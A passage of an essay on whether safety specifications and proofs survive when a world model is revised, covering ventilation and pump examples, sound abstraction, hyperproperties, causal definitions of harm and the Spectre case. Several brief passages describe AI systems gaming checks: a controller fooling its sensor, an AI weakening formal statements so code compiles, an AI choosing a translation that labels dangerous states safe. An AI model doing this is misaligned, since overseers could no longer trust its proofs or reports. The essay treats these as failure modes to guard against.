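But the rule was meant to keep the air safe to breathe, and on a smoky afternoon the controller can meet it by opening the dampers and filling the rooms with smoke. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include all potential effects relevant to the safety specification. The old model met that requirement because smoke isn't relevant to a rule about carbon dioxide. A broader rule, such as "nobody is harmed by the air", would make smoke relevant, but the engineers could not have checked that rule against smoke until the model included smoke.

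### A theory without carbon dioxide

Finally, suppose the owners adopted the limit to prevent airborne infection. People breathe out carbon dioxide and viruses together, and outdoor air dilutes both. If a building uses only outdoor air to reduce the virus, a low carbon dioxide reading therefore suggests a low dose of virus. The engineers now adopt a model of infection, whose states record how many people in a room are infectious and how much virus is in the air. This model has no variable for carbon dioxide.

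This change is a replacement. A scrubber removes carbon dioxide but not the virus, and a particle filter does the opposite. A filtered room at 1,500 ppm may therefore be safer than a scrubbed room at 900 ppm, and the amount of virus in a room does not determine its carbon dioxide concentration. The old specification can't be evaluated in the new model, so the old certificate no longer applies.

The formula "below 1,000 ppm" doesn't include the reason for the rule, so the engineers have to go back to what the owners wanted. If the owners were concerned only about infection, the engineers need a limit on virus, and 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide doesn't convert into one. If the owners also wanted to keep people from getting drowsy in stale air, the model still needs a variable for carbon dioxide.

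The engineers could also have kept carbon dioxide in the model and added the virus as well. The old rule could still be evaluated, the certificate might still hold, and the controller could go on scrubbing the air in a room full of infectious people. So the same discovery can make a specification undefined, or the specification can still work but no longer address the danger, depending on how the engineers revise the model.

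Armstrong's *Generalised models* uses the term "model splintering" for what can go wrong when we move from one imperfect model to another. The term is useful because it doesn't imply that the new model is completely correct. The infection model, for example, will also omit some hazards.

### Wrong predictions, Goodhart's law and a changing world

Models are often wrong in a more ordinary way, by predicting the wrong value for a quantity. Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith's *Escape from model-land* (2019) warns against confusing quantities in a model with quantities in the world, and recommends basing decisions on the best estimate of the real-world quantities. If the model predicts 900 ppm and a sensor shows 1,200, anyone can see that the prediction is 300 ppm too low.

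Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a million and a thousand steps, that is about 99.9%. But if the sensor is in the duct that collects the outgoing air from both vents, it reads exactly 900 ppm in the divided room, as the old model predicts. The old model can predict every reading correctly while people breathe air at 1,500 ppm, so an allowance for wrongly predicted readings doesn't cover this failure.

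This matters for agents that revise their own models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* points to methods that learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, which is the accuracy lost by simplifying. Such a measure helps if it compares the right quantities. If it compared only average concentrations, the well-mixed room would have zero error.

Goodhart's law, often summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a different problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may match our judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. For example, a controller might learn to blow scrubbed air straight at the sensor. The vocabulary would stay the same, and the controller's own actions would make the reading misleading. In the divided room, the reading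 would be misleading even without a controller, because the northern half would reach 1,500 ppm under a fixed airflow.

The two problems can make each other worse. If the engineers translate the rule as a limit on the average, a controller that also saves energy has no reason to switch on the ceiling fan, which uses power without changing the average.

The world can change as well as the model. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that advanced AI systems will create situations in which the categories behind our values change their meaning. He distinguishes this from distribution shift, a statistical change in the cases a system meets. His example is a system trained to be "transparent" when that meant giving clear explanations. Later it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" now has two meanings,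 clear explanation and faithful explanation, and the original training provides no way to distinguish them.

This choice resembles the one between average and maximum, although in that case the room always had two halves and only the engineers' description changed. Spizzirri adds that collecting new data on people's preferences won't help, because people express them in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong. Once someone has pointed out the distinction, people can say which kind of transparency they want, and office workers can say that they care about the air near their desks. Old data alone can't answer these questions, so someone has to notice the new distinction and ask people about it.

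### Loud and silent failure

Under the mathematical definition, any change in the set of states is easy to notice because φ is undefined for the new model. Software can miss such a change. Engineers write a specification as text with names in it, such as "co2(room) < 1000", and the verifier will accept any model that provides something called "co2" for something called "room". A specification can therefore fail loudly, when the software rejects it as ill-formed, or silently, when it still compiles but means something else.

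If the new model has concentrations only for half-rooms, the software reports an unknown name, and an engineer has to look into it. But if a colleague has kept the old name for convenience and computes it as the average of the two halves, the verifier reports a pass.

Some silent failures leave the specification with no content. The new model might record people by half-room and leave the old list of occupied rooms empty. "Every occupied room is below 1,000 ppm" is then true because the list has no rooms on it. Averages can fail in a similar way. In Lean, a language in which computers check mathematical proofs, dividing by zero gives zero, as *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) notes in its instructions for judging translations into Lean. If a revision removed all of a room's sensors from the model, their average would be zero divided by zero, so the room would be recorded at 0 ppm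 and meet the limit.

When engineers revise a world model, they translate from one formal vocabulary to another, and a program can check the result without checking that it means the same as the original. Mathematicians who use AI to translate ordinary mathematics from English into Lean have a good deal of experience with this problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that writes "prime" where the original sentence had "odd", and explains that Lean does not catch a mistranslation that compiles.

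*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an attempt to catch such errors automatically. One file defined "congruent number", a technical term in number theory, as "true". With tighter checks, the system produced a correct definition but left out the theorem. A later file contained only half of the statement. Each new check let another kind of failure through, because inspecting the form of the code cannot settle whether it means the same as the original. The paper calls it an open question how often files that compile are unfaithful. These examples show that silent failures happen, but they do not provide a rate that could be applied to safety specifications.

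*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) helps explain which errors survive. It considers the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set must not be empty. This makes the statement false, so no one can prove it, and the failed attempt reveals the error. Other faulty translations are still provable, so proving them does not reveal the error, and later proofs can build on them.

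Safety specifications probably undergo the same selection. If a translation is too strict, the verifier rejects reasonable plans, and people complain about the delays or the electricity bill. People have less reason to question a translation that is too lax, because it produces the certificates they wanted. The mistakes that remain after a few months of use will therefore tend to be the lax ones.

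For this reason, silent failure is usually more dangerous. A runtime monitor may not catch it, especially if its sensors measure the quantity that the mistaken translation refers to. The parts of a safety system can also become inconsistent with each other. Zou notes that simulators, monitors and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) may each contain a different interpretation of acceptable risk. After a revision, the verifier might use the maximum while the monitor still checks the average. The monitor would then give no warning if the verifier's forecast of the maximum was too low.

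Loud failure can also be dangerous. In an office, the engineers can open the windows while they rewrite the rule. An aircraft or an intensive care unit may have no safe way to wait, and a controller that stops because its specification is undefined could kill people sooner than one that keeps running on a slightly wrong rule. Silent failure is worse when the system has a safe state to fall back on.

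People can also turn an error that the software reports into one that goes unnoticed. An engineer with a deadline can remove an error message about a missing "co2(room)" in one line by defining it as the average. AI systems that do this work may do the same if their developers reward them for code that compiles. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to its AI system, which forbid it to weaken a statement or quietly reinterpret it to get a proof through. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the system must leave the proof open and flag it. Lean uses the word "sorry" to mark a missing proof, and the instructions include the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." A team revising a world model could adopt the same rule and leave "co2(room)" undefined until someone has decided whose air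 it refers to.

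## When does a safety proof survive a more detailed model?

Once people have decided what the old model's terms refer to in the new model, they may not need a new proof. The old proof also covers the more detailed model if the old model made enough allowance for what its builders didn't know. Computer scientists have an exact condition for when this holds.

### Sound abstraction

The condition is that the old model must be a sound abstraction of the new one, which means that it allows for every behaviour the detailed model can show. Dalrymple and colleagues define the term in a footnote. Let X be the set of detailed states and f the detailed dynamics, which gives a probability distribution over the next state for each current one. The simpler model has its own states A and its own dynamics g, and a relation a links each detailed state to the abstract states that describe it. The simpler model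 is a sound abstraction if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "and then". On the left, the detailed model takes a step and one describes the result in simple terms. On the right, one describes the starting state in simple terms and the simple model takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side must allow for everything on the left, though it may allow for more.

The footnote doesn't specify how to compare the two sides. But world models in the paper can return a set of distributions, and for these there is a natural reading, at least if each detailed state x belongs to one abstract state a(x). For every x, replacing each detailed state in the distribution f(x) with its abstract state and adding up the probabilities must give one of the distributions in the set g(a(x)).

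Dalrymple and colleagues were thinking of builders who derive a simpler model from the laws of physics. The same condition applies to engineers who start with a simple world model and later refine it into a more detailed one.

### A bound that carries over

Suppose engineers model a tank's cooling pump with two states, "running" and "failed". They know only that a running pump fails with a probability between 0 and 0.01 at each step. A failed pump stays failed. In the worst case, the probability of failure within ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096.

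The engineers then learn that a cool pump fails with probability 0.002 per step and a warm one with probability 0.008, so they split "running" into "cool" and "warm". Both probabilities are in the old range, so the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one, however the pump warms and cools. Even a pump that stays warm throughout fails within ten steps with probability 0.077, so the old bound is still true, though loose.

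The certificate carries over as well. As in the road junction example, it is a list of numbers, except that here they also depend on how many steps are left. "Failed" gets 1, and "running" with k steps left gets 1 − 0.99ᵏ. A checker confirms that no number is smaller than the average of the numbers one step later. For the new model, one can simply give "cool" and "warm" the number that "running" had. For a warm pump with ten steps left, the average one step later is

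0.008 × 1 + 0.992 × 0.0865 = 0.0938,

which is below the pump's own number, 0.0956.

Next, the engineers discover that the pump sometimes runs dry, and that a dry pump fails with probability 0.03 per step. This is outside the old range, so the old model is no longer a sound abstraction. The same check now gives 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0865 = 0.114, which is too high, and a pump that is dry for all ten steps fails with probability 0.263.

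This doesn't prove that the pump is unsafe. If it can be dry for only one step in ten and is cool for the other nine, its probability of failure is about 0.047. But proving that requires a model whose state includes how long the pump has been dry, and the old model's state doesn't include this.

The condition must hold for every detailed state, so it is stricter than fitting the data. A pump that is cool 90% of the time and dry 10% of the time has an average failure rate of 0.0048 per step, so years of maintenance records could support a ceiling of 0.01. If an AI system then takes over the controls and saves energy by letting the water level drop, the pump may be dry most of the time. The old average would no longer apply, because it depended on how people ran the pump.

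An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each transition probability and lets a controller choose between actions. David Dalrymple has pointed to such abstractions in response to the objection that a realistic world model has far too many states to check. A finite interval model can give sound bounds even for a continuous system, but the ranges may be so wide that the bounds don't justify using the proposed policy, which is then never released. Refining the model to narrow these ranges may let the verifier approve policies that it previously had to reject.

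### Simulation

The equivalent for models without probabilities is a simulation relation. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the standard definition. Each model comes with labels that list which predicates are true in each state. The abstract model simulates the detailed one if one can pair detailed states with abstract states in a way that meets these conditions:

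- Every initial state of the detailed model has a partner among the initial states of the abstract model.
- Partners have the same labels for the predicates that the models share.
- Whenever the detailed model can take a step, the abstract model can take a step from the partner state, and the two resulting states are also partners.

If the abstract model simulates the detailed one, every rule that holds in the abstract model also holds in the detailed one, provided that the rule uses only predicates the two models share and belongs to the logic ACTL*. ACTL* rules are about all possible futures, such as "the pump never fails" or "after every alarm, the pump eventually stops".

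The proof follows any behaviour of the detailed model one step at a time, moving to a partner state in the abstract model at each step. This gives an abstract behaviour with the same labels, so if the detailed behaviour broke the rule, the abstract one would too. But all abstract behaviours satisfy the rule, so all detailed behaviours must as well.

A violation found in an abstract model may not exist in the detailed one. A common way to build an abstract model is to group detailed states into clusters, which become the new states. The result usually allows behaviours that the detailed model doesn't, because a path can enter a cluster at one state and leave from another, even if the detailed model has no path between the two. If the verifier finds a violation in the abstract model, somebody has to check it against the detailed one, as *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control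 policies* (2014) points out.

A rule about all futures can also be true only because the model gets stuck and has no further behaviours that could violate it. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) applies the theorem to Petri nets, a notation for processes that run side by side. Petri nets can deadlock, so the paper first converts them into a suitable form. Engineers who refine a world model should similarly make sure that the new model doesn't get stuck.

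### The labels come first

Someone has to label the new states in a revised world model. Because partners must have the same labels, the result can depend on how that person labels the states.

Suppose the engineers find that the pump can also run at half flow. At each step, a pump at full flow stops with probability 0.004 and drops to half flow with probability 0.02. A pump at half flow also stops with probability 0.004. The engineers must then decide whether a pump at half flow counts as "running" or "failed".

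If half flow counts as running, the old model is a sound abstraction, and the probability of failure within ten steps is about 4%, well within the old bound. If it counts as failed, the probability of failure per step is 0.024, which is outside the old range, and the probability of failure within ten steps is about 22%. The detailed model is the same in both cases, and both calculations are correct. Whether half flow is enough depends on how much cooling the tank needs, which the old model did not include.

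The theorem applies only after someone has decided what "failed" means in the new model, just as someone had to choose between the average and the maximum in the divided office. It then provides a precise test of whether the old proof still works under that choice. Because the theorem doesn't determine that choice, it can't resolve an ontological crisis.

### Properties that refinement can destroy

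Some requirements, such as a requirement that something remain possible, don't survive refinement even when everyone agrees on the labels. Suppose a specification requires that operators can always shut a plant down, meaning that from every state at least one possible behaviour leads to a shutdown. The engineers don't know how reliable a valve is, so their model allows it either to close on command, which leads to a shutdown, or to stay open. The model therefore meets the requirement. Later they learn that the valve always jams when it is hot. The old model is still a sound abstraction because it allowed for jamming, but the requirement fails because the plant can't be shut down while the valve is hot.

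In the old model, the shutdown was possible only because nobody had ruled it out. The engineers could instead have required the valve to close within five seconds whenever an operator presses the button. This rule covers every behaviour, so a proof of it would have still held in the more detailed model. But they couldn't have proved it in the old model, and rightly so, because they knew too little about the valve.

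Less obviously, a proof of secrecy can fail in a more detailed model even when the coarse model is a sound abstraction. Suppose a system holds a secret bit and publishes an output bit. The coarse model allows any output with any secret, so someone who sees the output can't rule out either value of the secret. In the detailed model, the output always equals the secret, so anyone who sees the output learns the secret. The coarse model is still a sound abstraction, because its four possible behaviours include both of the detailed model's, (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Hypercontracts* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a component leaks a secret although its specification allows everything it does.

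Whether the secret leaks depends on the whole set of behaviours the system allows. Publishing a 1 when the secret is 1 would be harmless if the system could also have published a 1 when the secret was 0. Requirements on such a set are called hyperproperties, a term that *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) credits to Clarkson and Schneider. Secrecy is the standard example, and average response time is another.

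The problem also occurs in ordinary software. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program whose concurrent threads share a stack. If every stack operation happens in a single instant, the order in which the threads run can't be used to leak a secret variable. When the paper replaces this idealised stack with a published design that correctly refines it, the secret can leak.

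*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the problem that refinement can fail to preserve secrecy to a 1989 paper. Some call it the refinement paradox, though *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement was only meant to preserve what a specification describes, not every property of the specification itself. That is a fair defence of refinement, but it doesn't help someone whose safety specification includes secrecy. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since their specifications can contain hyperproperties, a class that includes secrecy.

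The strictest secrecy requirement, noninterference, is that the output depend only on public information. If a set of behaviours meets this requirement, every subset does too, so the requirement still holds when refinement rules behaviours out. But the coarse model in the example doesn't meet it, because its output can vary while the public information stays the same. A weaker requirement, generalized noninterference, is that for any two behaviours there is a third that combines the public part of one with the secret part of the other. The coarse model meets this requirement, but the refined one doesn't. A vague model may therefore be unable to meet the requirement that refinement preserves, and may meet only one that refinement can break.

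The alternative is to place stronger requirements on the refinement. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) counts a refinement as security-preserving only if certain conditions that imply secrecy carry over from the abstract model to the detailed one. This works, but besides proving soundness, engineers must also check for new ways to leak information. For example, if the detailed model includes how long a system takes to reply, that time may reveal a secret even if the content of the reply does not.

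### When does an action cause harm?

"Never harm anyone" is probably the rule most people would want in a safety specification. Whether it survives refinement depends on what "harm" means, although it seems to be a rule about every behaviour, which is the kind that survives. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, one of their co-authors, as a proposal for defining the word precisely.

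Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm by means of a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from its causes. One can intervene on a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and then work out what else changes. The model also needs a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a default utility, which is roughly what the person could expect. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

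- The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
- There is an alternative action and a better outcome such that taking the actual action rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

To test for causation, one changes the action to the alternative and checks whether the better outcome follows, optionally holding other variables at their actual values. Harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something worse when no variables are held fixed.

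The default separates harm from a failure to help. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. People can disagree about the default, which Beckers and colleagues consider an advantage because it shows what the disagreement is about.

In their main example, a self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car that it would otherwise hit in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. Bob is injured, but much less badly than he would have been in a collision with the stationary car. The utility is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car, and the default utility is 1. The question is whether the car harmed Bob.

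A simple model has only three variables: whether there is a stationary car, whether Bob's car steers into the fence, and how Bob fares. If Bob's car had done nothing, he would have hit the stationary car and the utility would have been 0. The definition of harm allows the stationary car's presence to be held fixed, but that doesn't help him. No alternative gives a better outcome, so Bob is not harmed under the definition.

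Beckers and colleagues add two variables, for whether Bob's car hits the fence and whether it hits the stationary car. His car actually hits the fence and misses the stationary car. We can now suppose that it doesn't steer into the fence, while holding "hits the stationary car" at its actual value, "no". Bob then hits nothing and is unhurt. So steering into the fence caused him to be injured rather than unhurt, and his car harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because in reality doing nothing would have been worse.

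Bob claims he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third action and he is right, the harm is also strict.

There is a good reason to hold "hits the stationary car" at "no" even though the car drives straight at it. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but the heart attack surely harmed him. Under the definition, the heart attack harmed him only if the model distinguishes death from the heart attack from death from the cannonball.

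The models with three and five variables make the same predictions about how Bob fares under every combination of action and traffic. A proof that he avoids the worst injury therefore carries over from one model to the other, but a proof that nobody harms him does not, because the same accident is labelled "no harm" in one and "harm" in the other. The theorem about simulation does not apply when the labels differ in this way.

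### Can the verdict keep changing?

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, asked how often such verdicts can change. He considered only conservative additions to a model, which are new variables that leave all relations between the old ones unchanged. In one of his examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee after an assassin has decided not to poison it. In a simple model, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival. When a variable is added for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, the antidote is no longer a cause, which agrees with what most people think.

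Halpern proved that whether A counts as a cause of B can alternate endlessly between yes and no as variables are added to a model. In the first model, A and B are unrelated variables that both equal 1. The second model adds a variable X that is normally 1, and B becomes 0 if both A and X are 0. A is now a cause of B, because B would have depended on A if X had been 0. The third model adds a variable Y that normally copies X. If the equation for B makes B equal 0 whenever A is 1 and X and Y differ, the test for causation fails and A is no longer a cause. Adding new pairs of variables can repeat this any number of times.

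Halpern called the result "somewhat disconcerting" but didn't expect it to matter much in practice, because it depends on new variables taking abnormal values. He therefore ranked possible situations by how normal they are. Suppose we consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one, and that a new variable's value is abnormal whenever it departs from the variable's equation. Then a single event that isn't a cause in the old model can't become one in the new model. Several events taken together can change from not being a cause to being one, but at most once. Halpern admitted that the assumption about the new variables is strong.

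This theorem doesn't apply directly to harm, because Halpern proved it for a definition of causation that he and Judea Pearl published in 2005, and the definition of harm uses a later version. In the later version, one may hold variables only at their actual values. Since X is actually 1, one can't hold it at 0, so the endless alternation can't start in this way.

The later version has a different problem, which follows from the definitions. If the utilities and the default stay the same, a conservative addition can change the verdict on a single action only from "no harm" to "harm". If an action counts as harmful in the old model, some test using the old variables shows this, and the addition doesn't change that test's result. But the new variables allow new tests, so an action that counted as harmless may become harmful, as in Bob's case.

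If an engineer proves that a system harms somebody, the proof still holds after any conservative addition to the model. But a safety certificate asserts that the system harms nobody, and a proof of that might not hold after such an addition.

A normality condition would make the verdict for Bob "no harm" in both models. It would rule out the test that showed harm to him, because a car that drives towards an obstacle and doesn't hit it departs from the equation for collisions. But the same condition would also rule out the test that showed the heart attack to be harmful, and the extra variables were included to get that case right.

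In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson reject the definition as too permissive, because an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful. They compare the action with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that gives the patient a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, their account implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong.

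The dispute is unresolved, but the rival definition also depends on which actions the model contains. Richens and his co-authors remark that strict harm is roughly the largest harm, by their own measure, over all possible default actions, with a cut-off. Adding actions to the list can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged, so each alternative that engineers add to the model could make an existing action count as strictly harmful.

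A simpler specification would leave out causation and limit the probability of severe injury. Severe injury is a property of states, so if the old model is a sound abstraction and the labels agree, the bound survives. I think this is the better choice wherever it expresses enough of what people want, but it often won't. The rule "nobody is injured" would forbid everything Bob's car could do, and a limit on total injuries wouldn't distinguish between a crash the car caused and one it failed to prevent. To make that distinction, a specification has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on the variables and actions in the model.

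### Causal abstraction

Researchers have also asked when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. The condition resembles the one for sound abstraction. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result into coarse terms should give the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition of this kind in 2017 and called it an exact transformation.

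*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that this condition is too weak. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model has only one situation with a positive probability, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. The paper therefore proposed a series of stricter conditions. In the strictest, each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables, and the models must give matching results for every intervention that the translation covers.

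One of their examples is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33. A campaign can run either of two advertisements, and voters in the same group respond in the same way. A coarse model that records only each group's vote total predicts the effects of the advertisements correctly. But if someone persuades voter 3 individually, no intervention in the coarse model clearly corresponds to this. A new capability can therefore undermine an abstraction even if the world stays the same. In this case, a model that works well for a campaign that can only buy advertisements is a poor summary for an AI system that can talk to each voter.

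This also explains what went wrong with Bob. The three-variable model is an abstraction of the five-variable one if people intervene only on the three variables they share. The test for harm requires intervening on a different variable, "hits the stationary car", which has no counterpart in the simpler model. Beckers and Halpern left for future work the question of how to apply this kind of causation across models.

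A stricter notion of abstraction wouldn't necessarily help. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to unify many of the existing definitions. It also introduces a stronger definition, which requires each mechanism to match, as well as the answers to questions about the whole model. Bob's two models meet this requirement, because the old rule for his injuries is equivalent to a small diagram of the new rules, but they still give different answers about whether the car harmed him.

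*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives an algorithm that constructs a coarse model from a detailed one and a translation. The coarse model's results for every counterfactual question in its vocabulary are consistent with the detailed model, even if the translation loses relevant information. This could help with specifications that contain counterfactual questions, which Dalrymple and colleagues also allow. But the algorithm starts from the detailed model, whereas engineers who revise a world model already have a coarse one and a proof about it. They could use the algorithm to build a second coarse model and compare it with the first.

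Most abstractions of real systems will be only approximately right. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the theory to such cases, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) studies measures of how far a coarse model is from being a valid abstraction. For a safety proof, the measure has to cover the worst case. If the pump were rarely dry, the model of it would have a small average error, but the bound would still fail for a controller that keeps the pump dry.

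Agreement between two models also doesn't guarantee that either is right about the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that an abstraction can turn a model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions into one that doesn't. The reverse can happen too, so engineers can't assume that the more detailed of two models is the more accurate one.

Much of the recent interest in causal abstraction comes from people who want to know whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes definitions that match each variable of the algorithm with particular neurons from definitions that let the network encode the information less directly. But if the translation between algorithm and network is unconstrained and the models have to meet only minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm,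 as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether causal abstraction is enough to interpret a network.

When people revise a world model, they might ask an AI system to find a translation between the old and new models under which the old safety certificate still holds. If any translation is acceptable, the system may find one that labels dangerous states "safe", and the proof will pass. People therefore need to settle which states are labeled safe before they search for a translation, and reject any translation that changes those labels.

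## What happened when the models behind real verified systems were revised?

Computer security has a well-documented case of people revising a model, the standard description of a processor, after they had written specifications and proofs in its terms. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that let a program learn secrets that should have been out of its reach according to that description. The chips had worked this way for years before people knew about it.

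### What the standard model leaves out

Programmers reason about a processor through its instruction set architecture, the interface that chip makers publish. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, models this interface as a state machine. A state consists of the contents of memory and of the registers, the processor's small working stores, and each instruction takes the machine from one state to the next. The model gives the result of every instruction but not the time it takes. In Reineke's toy processor, a division takes one clock cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 otherwise, so anyone who can time the program learns something about the divisor.

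Real processors have much more hidden state. Caches hold copies of recently used data because main memory is slow, and predictors guess which way a program will branch. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a paper by five Google engineers, describes the relation between the two levels as a mapping in which many hidden states can correspond to one official state. The detailed model is therefore a refinement, and a well-behaved one, because a correctly built processor passes through exactly the official states that the instruction set specifies. A proof that a program computes the right answer carries over to the detailed model, but a proof of secrecy may not, because secrecy is a hyperproperty and an attacker may be able to observe the hidden state.

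Spectre exploits speculative execution, in which a processor waiting for a value from memory guesses how the program will continue and carries on. If the guess was wrong, the processor restores its registers from a saved copy. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks* that people had assumed such errors didn't matter for security, because the processor undoes them. But it doesn't undo changes to the cache, so instructions that should never have run can leave traces of secret data there, which another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the problem on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips. Meltdown, a related flaw found mainly in Intel processors, let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system.

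In slides for a 2019 talk, Kocher asked whether Spectre was a bug and pointed out that everything complied with the architecture's specification. The predictors learned from history as intended, and the processor restored the official state correctly. Kocher objected that the specification was too weak because it did not require the processor to keep anything secret from other programs.

### Constant-time code before and after 2018

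Cryptographers protect keys from timing attacks by writing "constant-time" code, whose running time may vary, but not with the secret. According to Reineke, programmers before 2018 commonly assumed that code was safe if it never branched on a secret, used a secret to choose a memory address, or passed a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

These rules were already a response to an earlier gap in the model, because researchers had demonstrated practical timing attacks as far back as 1996. To state the rules formally, they kept the instruction set and added a list of what an attacker might observe at each step, mainly the direction of each branch and the address of each memory access. Write s ~ s′ if two starting states differ only in their secrets, and O(s) for the sequence of observations from s. A program is constant-time if

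O(s) = O(s′) whenever s ~ s′.

*Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2019) shows how a program can meet this definition and still leak. In its example, a program receives a number and checks that it is below 4. If it is, the program looks up that entry in a public table and uses the result as the position to read in a second table. A secret key is stored just after the tables. If the number is 9, the check fails and the program skips both lookups, so in the old model the only observation is that the check failed, whatever the key is. A speculating processor may guess that the check will succeed, read a byte of the key, and use that byte as the position to read in the second table. If the byte is 17 in one run and 200 in another, the processor accesses different addresses, and the cache shows which.

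Cauligi and colleagues therefore defined speculative constant-time. They let the attacker choose a schedule D, which fixes every guess the processor makes and the order in which it carries out instructions. A program is safe if, roughly,

O_D(s) = O_D(s′) for every schedule D, whenever s ~ s′.

The new definition still compares two runs that differ only in their secrets. Programmers still mark which data are secret, and the observations are still mostly branches and addresses. But the new definition also includes runs that could never happen in the old model. One possible schedule executes every instruction in order without guessing, so code that meets the new definition also meets the old one. The converse doesn't hold for real software, and the researchers' checking tool found leaks in code from the cryptographic libraries libsodium, OpenSSL and curve25519-donna.

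They also avoided modeling the predictors in detail. They gave the attacker control over every guess, so the definition holds for any predictor that doesn't itself leak secrets. This is the same idea as allowing a wide range of failure rates for a pump, and it means a new branch predictor design need not invalidate the proof.

Others revised the goal differently. *SPECTECTOR* (2018) introduced speculative non-interference, which requires that speculation reveal nothing beyond what the program already reveals when it runs in order. A program that branches on a password could meet this requirement and still fail speculative constant-time. Both definitions are reasonable, but speculative non-interference covers only the leaks that speculation adds, while speculative constant-time covers leaks of the secret with or without speculation. Cauligi and colleagues report that OpenSSL's developers instead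 narrowed their promise by changing the library's security model to explicitly exclude "physical system side channels".

No authority chose among these options. Academic researchers wrote the new definitions, and some had worked on the old one. Gilles Barthe, a co-author of the speculative version, had helped build a 2016 tool for checking ordinary constant-time code. *SPECTECTOR* appeared 11 months after the disclosure and speculative constant-time after 21 months. That is quick for a new formal theory, but billions of devices were using the affected processors the whole time.

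### Repairs that made no difference in the old model

Google's engineers had to protect the Chrome browser before researchers had worked out the theory. Chrome runs code from untrusted websites and relied partly on checks in its JavaScript engine to keep that code away from other data in the same process. Mcilroy and colleagues tried placing a barrier against speculation at every branch, which made a standard benchmark run 2.8 times slower. Another repair added arithmetic that replaced a dangerous memory position with a harmless one whenever the processor had guessed wrong. The slowdown was then 10% or 19%, depending on how widely they applied the repair.

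In the instruction-set model, the added arithmetic never changes anything, because that model has no wrong guesses. An optimising compiler is supposed to remove such calculations. Mcilroy and colleagues report that one of their own engineers added an optimisation that unintentionally removed some of the Spectre protections. The change was correct by the old standard. This is an example of the silent failure described earlier, in a team that knew about the problem and was working on it. Anyone who revises a world model could make the same mistake if some of their tools still use the old one.

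The team eventually concluded that software checks inside a single process could not guarantee secrecy on current hardware. Chrome switched to putting different websites in separate processes, which relies on the hardware and operating system to keep them apart. The engineers still aimed to stop one site from reading another's data, but they no longer relied on checks within a process to do it.

### Contracts between hardware and software

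Kocher and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a lasting solution would require chip makers to specify what their processors may leak. After reading a draft of the Spectre paper, Intel's engineers said they would make one small change, revising the definition of an existing instruction, LFENCE, to specify that it blocks speculative execution.

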